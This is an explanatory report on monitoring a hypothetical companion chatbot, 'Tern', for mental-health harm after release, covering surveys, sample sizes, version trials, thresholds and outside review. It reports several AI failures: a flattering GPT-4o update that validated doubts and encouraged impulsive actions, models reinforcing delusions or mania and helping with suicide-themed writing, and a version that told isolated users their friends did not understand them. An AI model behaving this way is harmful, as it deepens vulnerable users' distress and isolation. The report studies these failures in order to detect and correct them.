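The question "How many people does Tern harm?" is too vague to answer. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, build each question from four parts: who is at risk, what exposes them to harm, which event counts as harm, and over what period. For Tern, the question could be how many of the adults who use it in the first week of a quarter score at least 6 points higher on the PHQ-9 eight weeks later. The denominator is everyone in that group who completed the PHQ-9 both times.

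The framework estimates exposure and harm separately, because a growing product can cause more harm in total while becoming safer per use. The four possible trends are:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If the estimates are too uncertain, the trend is "unclassifiable".

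Mengesha and colleagues tried this on conversations in which US users sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The harmful event was an assistant encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them. They estimated that these conversations rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and those with a harmful event from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share with a harmful event therefore fell from 60% to 33%, and they classified the trend as mitigating. Allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, the probability was 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

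The estimates of 2.4 and 4 million come from multiplying estimated user numbers by OpenAI's figure of 0.15% and then applying failure rates based on OpenAI's tests. They are probably far too high, because OpenAI chose test cases that its models were likely to fail and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The apparent improvement comes entirely from better test scores. A deployer can make much better estimates because it has the conversations and the user numbers.

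Counting reported incidents instead is easy but misleading. The same researchers found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, which is based on news reports. Only six of the twelve concerned individual people, and the rest were safety tests or general warnings. Such a count can also rise because journalists have become more interested.

### 2. Check symptoms in a random sample

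Tern's deployer invites a random sample of adult users to complete the PHQ-9 once at the start and again eight weeks later. It sends the invitations by email or text message so that people who stop using Tern can still complete the second questionnaire. A banner inside the app would mostly reach heavy users. The deployer immediately gives sources of help to anyone who reports thoughts of self-harm.

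Software that reads conversations could cover every active user at lower cost. OpenAI already uses AI judges to review millions of conversations for faults and their apparent effects on users. This is a good way to find bad replies, but it depends on what people type and can't track them after they stop using the assistant.

Check-ins raise privacy concerns, since a leak would reveal who is depressed. The deployer should store the scores separately from conversations, never use them for advertising or training, and delete the link between the scores and a person's account after the second score. People who refuse check-ins should get the same service as everyone else.

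Another objection is that such questions turn ordinary talk into a medical matter. Most people do not use assistants for mental health. In an analysis of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations, summarised by the medical information service epocrates, only 0.21% met a strict definition of seeking help for a psychological problem. Au Yeung and colleagues also warn that people may interpret their experiences through a diagnostic label they have read about.

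Inviting only people who discuss their mental health would miss harm to people who use the assistant for practical tasks. Zhao's trial suggests a small rise in loneliness among them. It would be better to invite both groups and limit the bother by keeping the sample small, asking each person only twice and attaching no diagnosis to the answers.

### 3. Ask about negative effects

At the second check-in, the deployer asks whether using Tern has had any bad effects, with an open question and a few items on sleep, dependence and time spent with other people. Users of both versions get the same questions. Detecting a rise in a common effect takes fewer respondents than detecting a rise in deterioration. For example, about 3,800 people per version are enough to detect a rise from 10% to 12% in the share who say they see less of their friends.

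Companies usually judge chat assistants by user ratings and return visits. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this approach failed with the GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The new version flattered users more, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

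*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that people who tried one version of ChatGPT before its release preferred its replies to those of the other candidate versions and were more likely to come back every day. Both of the usual measures, user preference and daily return, therefore favoured a version that OpenAI withdrew within days.

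### 4. Open a reporting channel

Even a large sample will contain few cases of the rarest harms, such as a first episode of psychosis. The deployer therefore needs a reporting form that users, relatives and clinicians can find without logging in.

In March 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. These emails were among the first signs of trouble with ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. A proper reporting channel would have sent these emails to a safety team, along with any similar ones that never reached an executive.

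Relatives and users often notice different things. In the reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed, loss of insight was 38 percentage points more common when people wrote about someone else than when they wrote about themselves. People who are losing touch with reality may not realise it, though relatives may also be more likely to report severe cases. Among people writing about themselves, 55% mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 9% of those writing about someone else. The second group's form didn't ask about diagnoses, so Tern should ask both groups the same questions.

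The relatives' form also asked which product the person used but not which version. Tern can add the version automatically when users report for themselves. When a relative reports, staff can look up the version but must not reveal anything from the conversations. Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, and many will be unusable. Morrin and colleagues set aside 52 of 237 submissions because they were empty, duplicated or too brief.

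The deployer is better placed to do this than support groups and regulators, who can't look up model versions or read the conversations. In the example, the deployer gets 60 reports about Tern in a quarter. Five are from relatives of version B users, who say the user talks to Tern through the night and has stopped seeing friends. The deployer can then look for the same pattern in the survey answers.

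### 5. Compare randomly assigned versions

The deployer randomly assigns users who agree to take part to version A or version B, and keeps them on that version for eight weeks. Comparing scores before and after a general release would be simpler, but the season, the news or a change in the mix of users could explain any difference.

Suppose that 6% of people reliably deteriorate with version A and 7% with version B. If all of Tern's users switched to B, the extra percentage point would mean 10,000 more people getting worse. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of people needed per version is:

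7.84 × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.07 × 0.93) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 9,500

This assumes that everyone gives both scores. If only 20% do, the deployer has to invite about 48,000 people per version.

#### How missing answers can mislead

Inviting more people makes up for the lost numbers but does not correct bias. The table shows two ways the 48,000 people on version B could give the wrong result. In each row, 20% of the people who did not get worse answer both times.

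| | Got worse | Of these, answered | Others who answered | Observed rate | Overall response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 2,880 (6%) | 576 (20.0%) | 9,024 | 6.0% | 20.0% |
| Version B is harmless but looks harmful | 2,880 (6%) | 680 (23.6%) | 9,024 | 7.0% | 20.2% |
| Version B is harmful but looks harmless | 3,360 (7%) | 570 (17.0%) | 8,928 | 6.0% | 19.8% |

In the second row, B's warmer tone keeps more struggling users in touch, so slightly more of them answer. In the third row, more struggling users give up on Tern and ignore its emails. Either change is enough to create or hide the whole signal while barely moving the overall response rate, so similar response rates for the two versions don't show that the comparison is reliable.

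Raising the response rate is better than inviting more people. With a 70% response rate, the deployer would need only about 13,600 invitations per version. The same false signal would then appear only if 82.5% of the people who got worse answered, a much bigger departure from everyone else's response rate. Payment and telephone calls would help. Paying $10 for each pair of scores from 19,000 people would cost Tern $190,000, which a company with a million users may well be able to afford.

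The deployer can also compare data that do not depend on answers, such as how many people on each version stop using Tern or trigger an alert. If the versions differ on these too, missing answers are less likely to explain the difference.

#### Simulated users

Tests with simulated users are the main alternative and should come first because they put nobody at risk. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) uses this kind of pre-release testing to compare an August version of GPT-5 with the October update. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents an open benchmark, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, that covers ordinary mental health conversations as well as emergencies.

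The largest independent comparison is by Transluce, which evaluates AI systems. In 2026, it simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users and 77 model variants, and scored 14 kinds of behaviour. The newest versions reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model. The range for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 was 69% to 82%. Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task, for example by helping with creative writing that seemed to be about the user's own suicide.

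OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to study how their consumer apps differ from the developer interfaces that most outsiders test. The apps showed banners with sources of help, but were otherwise not generally safer than the developer interfaces. Transluce has published the transcripts and a template of its agreements with the companies, which other deployers could copy.

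Random assignment makes two groups of real users alike on average, even though no two people have the same conversation. Transluce argues that these differences make comparisons as controlled as those in simulations impossible with real users, but this is true only of single conversations. Real users are also needed to measure whether people get worse, because simulations show only how a model behaves.

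#### Limits of comparing versions

Eight weeks is long compared with the time between model updates. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. A deployer that can't wait could release B to everyone except a random group kept on A, but this would expose most users to any harm B causes while the test runs.

A comparison of two versions also can't show that either one is safe, because it misses any harm they share. When OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update, it went back to the March version, which Altman's comments suggest was also too flattering, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. To look for shared harm, Tern's deployer could occasionally pay a random group of low-risk volunteers to take a break from Tern, as Zhao and colleagues did with AI assistants in general.

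### 6. Set signal thresholds in advance

Tern's deployer writes down what it will do about each possible result before anyone has seen the data. These thresholds assume about 9,500 pairs of scores per version:

| Deterioration with B, compared with A | Action |
|---|---|
| At least 0.7 points higher | Stop the release and investigate |
| Between 0.3 and 0.7 points higher | Keep testing |
| Less than 0.3 points higher, equal or lower | Release, if nothing else causes concern |

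If the versions are equally safe, chance alone will produce a gap of at least 0.7 points in the harmful direction about 2.5% of the time. The 0.3 threshold is there because a small test can easily miss harm. If the gap is below 0.3 points, the 95% interval excludes a rise of a full point. A harmless version would pass about four times in five, and one that added a full point would pass about once in 40.

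The margin of one point is a value judgement. A therapy product might choose half a point, but that would require about 37,000 pairs of scores per version. Repeated testing also adds false alarms. With six harmless versions a year, the chance of stopping at least one by mistake is about 14%. If the deployer checks the results before the eight weeks are over, it needs a stricter threshold for those early checks.

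If people wait for the results before deciding how to respond, they can too easily explain them away. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after the trial by MIT and OpenAI found that the heaviest users were worst off, safety researchers suggested reminders to take a break during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and OpenAI didn't act on the idea until months later, after reports of severe harm. The critics had a point about the study, but OpenAI could have agreed beforehand to respond to such a result with a simple precaution and a better study.

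Tern should let a named safety lead stop a release even when the numbers look good, and anyone who overrules that person should have to give the reasons in writing. Before OpenAI's April 2025 update, some of its expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the test users liked it. It has since promised to block releases on the basis of such judgements, even when the ratings are good.

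### 7. Have outside clinicians review serious cases

Deaths, suicide attempts, hospital admissions and new delusions need individual review. Two clinicians from outside the company read each case separately, without knowing which model version was involved, and a third settles disagreements. Each case needs more than one reviewer because clinicians often disagree about the quality of a reply.

The clinicians record whether Tern encouraged something dangerous or missed a clear warning, and whether it could happen again. They do not have to decide whether Tern caused the event. In the example, they find that version B told several isolated users that their friends did not really understand them.

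Employees could do this more cheaply, and some already do. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases. But employees have a stake in the answer, and they may be overloaded. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with disturbing messages. Outside clinicians would also be overloaded if they had to read every alert, so they should get only the serious cases and a small random sample of the rest.

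Reviewers need the conversation, which the deployer may already have deleted. Au Yeung and colleagues compare secure logs to flight recorders, but acknowledge that they reduce privacy. Tern could keep ordinary conversations only for as long as users choose and preserve a copy when someone reports a serious event. It would lose some evidence, especially when a relative reports an event months later, but the alternative is to keep millions of private conversations in case reviewers need a few.

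Legal risk is probably the strongest reason for a company not to look for harm. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that a court has combined several mental health cases about ChatGPT into one proceeding in California, and that lawyers intend to file more. An internal report that version B harms people would help anyone suing Tern.

A company that does not monitor for harm cannot rely on ignorance as a defence, because families often have the conversations on the user's own phone. A record showing that the company found and quickly corrected a fault could even help it. Lawmakers could lower the legal risk of monitoring by keeping reviewers' discussions out of court while leaving the conversations and the counts available as evidence. Without such protection, requiring companies to monitor may work better than asking them to, because every competitor would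 then face the same legal risk.

### 8. Change or withdraw the feature

At the end of the test, 7.1% of respondents using version B have deteriorated, compared with 6.0% of those using A. The 1.1-point difference exceeds the threshold. Uneven non-response could explain it, but users of B also more often report seeing less of their friends, and the relatives' reports and clinicians' findings fit that pattern. The deployer returns users of B to version A. It then removes the warmer tone from B and tests the result as version C, which still has the longer memory, in case memory was part of the problem.

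Speed matters more when a fault is dangerous. OpenAI changed the instructions for its April 2025 update late on the Sunday after release and started to restore the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Tern should rehearse restoring an earlier version before a fault requires it.

Adding a warning would be less disruptive, but people may ignore it. In 2025, a small notice on OpenAI's website said that ChatGPT could make mistakes, yet some users still believed the chatbot when it told them they could talk to spirits or were living in a simulation.

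Withdrawal can also hurt users. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5, some people found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. Tern should explain a change beforehand unless the danger is immediate, and should check on heavy users afterwards.

Deployers could also make an assistant so cautious that it is no use to someone who is sad. Reported harm would fall, partly because people would stop using it. Tern should therefore measure benefit in the same sample, including how many people reliably improve and how many complain that the assistant refused to talk or kept changing the subject. OpenAI checked for something similar when it gave ChatGPT notes about earlier signs of risk. In internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without the notes. That is encouraging, but the result covers ordinary chats, and overcaution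 would do the most damage in painful conversations that are not emergencies.

Commercial pressure usually discourages companies from withdrawing a popular feature. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company under such pressure is more likely to withdraw a popular feature if it has committed beforehand to a threshold for doing so.

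### 9. Publish rates with denominators

Tern then publishes the results, including those of the version it withdrew:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | 48,000 | 48,000 |
| Gave both scores | 9,600 (20.0%) | 9,620 (20.0%) |
| Reliably deteriorated | 576 (6.0%) | 682 (7.1%) |
| Said they saw less of their friends | 960 (10.0%) | 1,251 (13.0%) |
| Serious cases reviewed | 4 | 9 |
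| Harmful replies found in these cases | 1 | 5 |

The difference in deterioration is 1.1 points (0.4–1.8). Readers can see that only one in five people gave both scores, and can judge the result accordingly. Tern should also publish its questions, thresholds and average change scores, and let an independent analyst check the calculations.

Most companies publish less than this or nothing at all. OpenAI's estimates from October 2025 were a useful start because they came with denominators, but the choice of denominator makes a large difference. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, while only 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It warns that future figures may not be comparable with these because its methods will change. When a deployer changes its method, it should apply both the old and new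 methods to the same period so that readers can tell an improvement in safety from a change in measurement.

### Matching the programme to the product

*Technological folie à deux* argues for surveillance after release whether or not a company intends its model for clinical use. Every chat assistant needs some surveillance, but how much should depend on what people use it for and how many people use it.

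| | Therapy product | Companion | General-purpose assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom check-ins | Regularly, for every user who agrees | Random sample | Random sample, with extra heavy users |
| Main negative effects to ask about | Worse symptoms, failed exercises | Dependence, less contact with people | Dependence, false beliefs |
| Comparison of versions on symptoms | Every release that changes the treatment | Changes to tone, memory or personality | Major model updates |
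| Outside review | All serious cases | All serious cases | Serious cases in which the conversations seem relevant |

A therapy product should ask all its users about their symptoms, because they expect such questions. Users of a general-purpose assistant have less reason to answer, but an assistant with hundreds of millions of users can get a large enough sample by inviting a tiny fraction of them to take part.

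Small deployers have too few users to detect small differences, however much they spend. If an app has 5,000 users and 20% of them give both scores, it has 500 people per version, which is enough to detect a rise in deterioration from 6% to 11% but not a much smaller one. Such a company should still run a reporting channel, ask users about negative effects and have someone outside the company review serious cases. It can also use ready-made tests, such as the tool presented in *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*.

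Small companies that build on the same model could pool their results for version comparisons if they use the same scale and interval. The model's maker should do the largest tests, because its updates affect all of their users at once.

### Children and teenagers

Tern admits only adults, but some of its users will have lied about their age. Products that admit minors need a separate programme, because adult deterioration rates may not apply to minors and a child's consent to a symptom survey is not enough on its own. Requiring a parent's consent as well protects the child but excludes teenagers who hide their use from their parents, and these teenagers may be at higher risk. Anonymous surveys supervised by an ethics committee could reach some of them.

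Minors should also be able to report harm themselves. In the Human Line Project's collection, minors wrote 12 of the 95 accounts that people gave of their own experience, but only one of the 90 accounts written by others was about a minor.

ChatGPT has the best-documented separate arrangements for teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that the company automatically moves people into a teenage version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or its software estimates that they are under 18. Parents who link their account to their child's cannot read the conversations. If software and trained reviewers detect possible acute distress, the company may notify parents, sharing only the information they need to keep the child safe.

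Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that outside testers found serious faults in this system. They discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no alert reached a parent. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of such conversations. ChatGPT also failed to make more than a quarter of the crisis referrals the testers thought necessary. Test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even when the tester claimed to be 13.

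OpenAI disputes the findings and told the Associated Press that most of the testing may have happened before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, which receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. Even if OpenAI is right, parents who link an account could reasonably assume that the alerts work straight away, so the company should tell them when protection starts.

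OpenAI could settle much of the argument with its own data. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, the Youth AI Safety Institute asks how many families have linked accounts, how long alerts take to arrive and how often the system fails to send one. Chakarian (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that OpenAI had released its first report on teenage use by October 2026. Every deployer that admits minors should regularly publish figures on linked families, alert delays and missed alerts, and test its alerts with dummy accounts after each update. It should also keep minors out of experiments with new versions until these pass the adult test, and then monitor minors separately, because a version that is safe for adults may still harm a 14-year-old.
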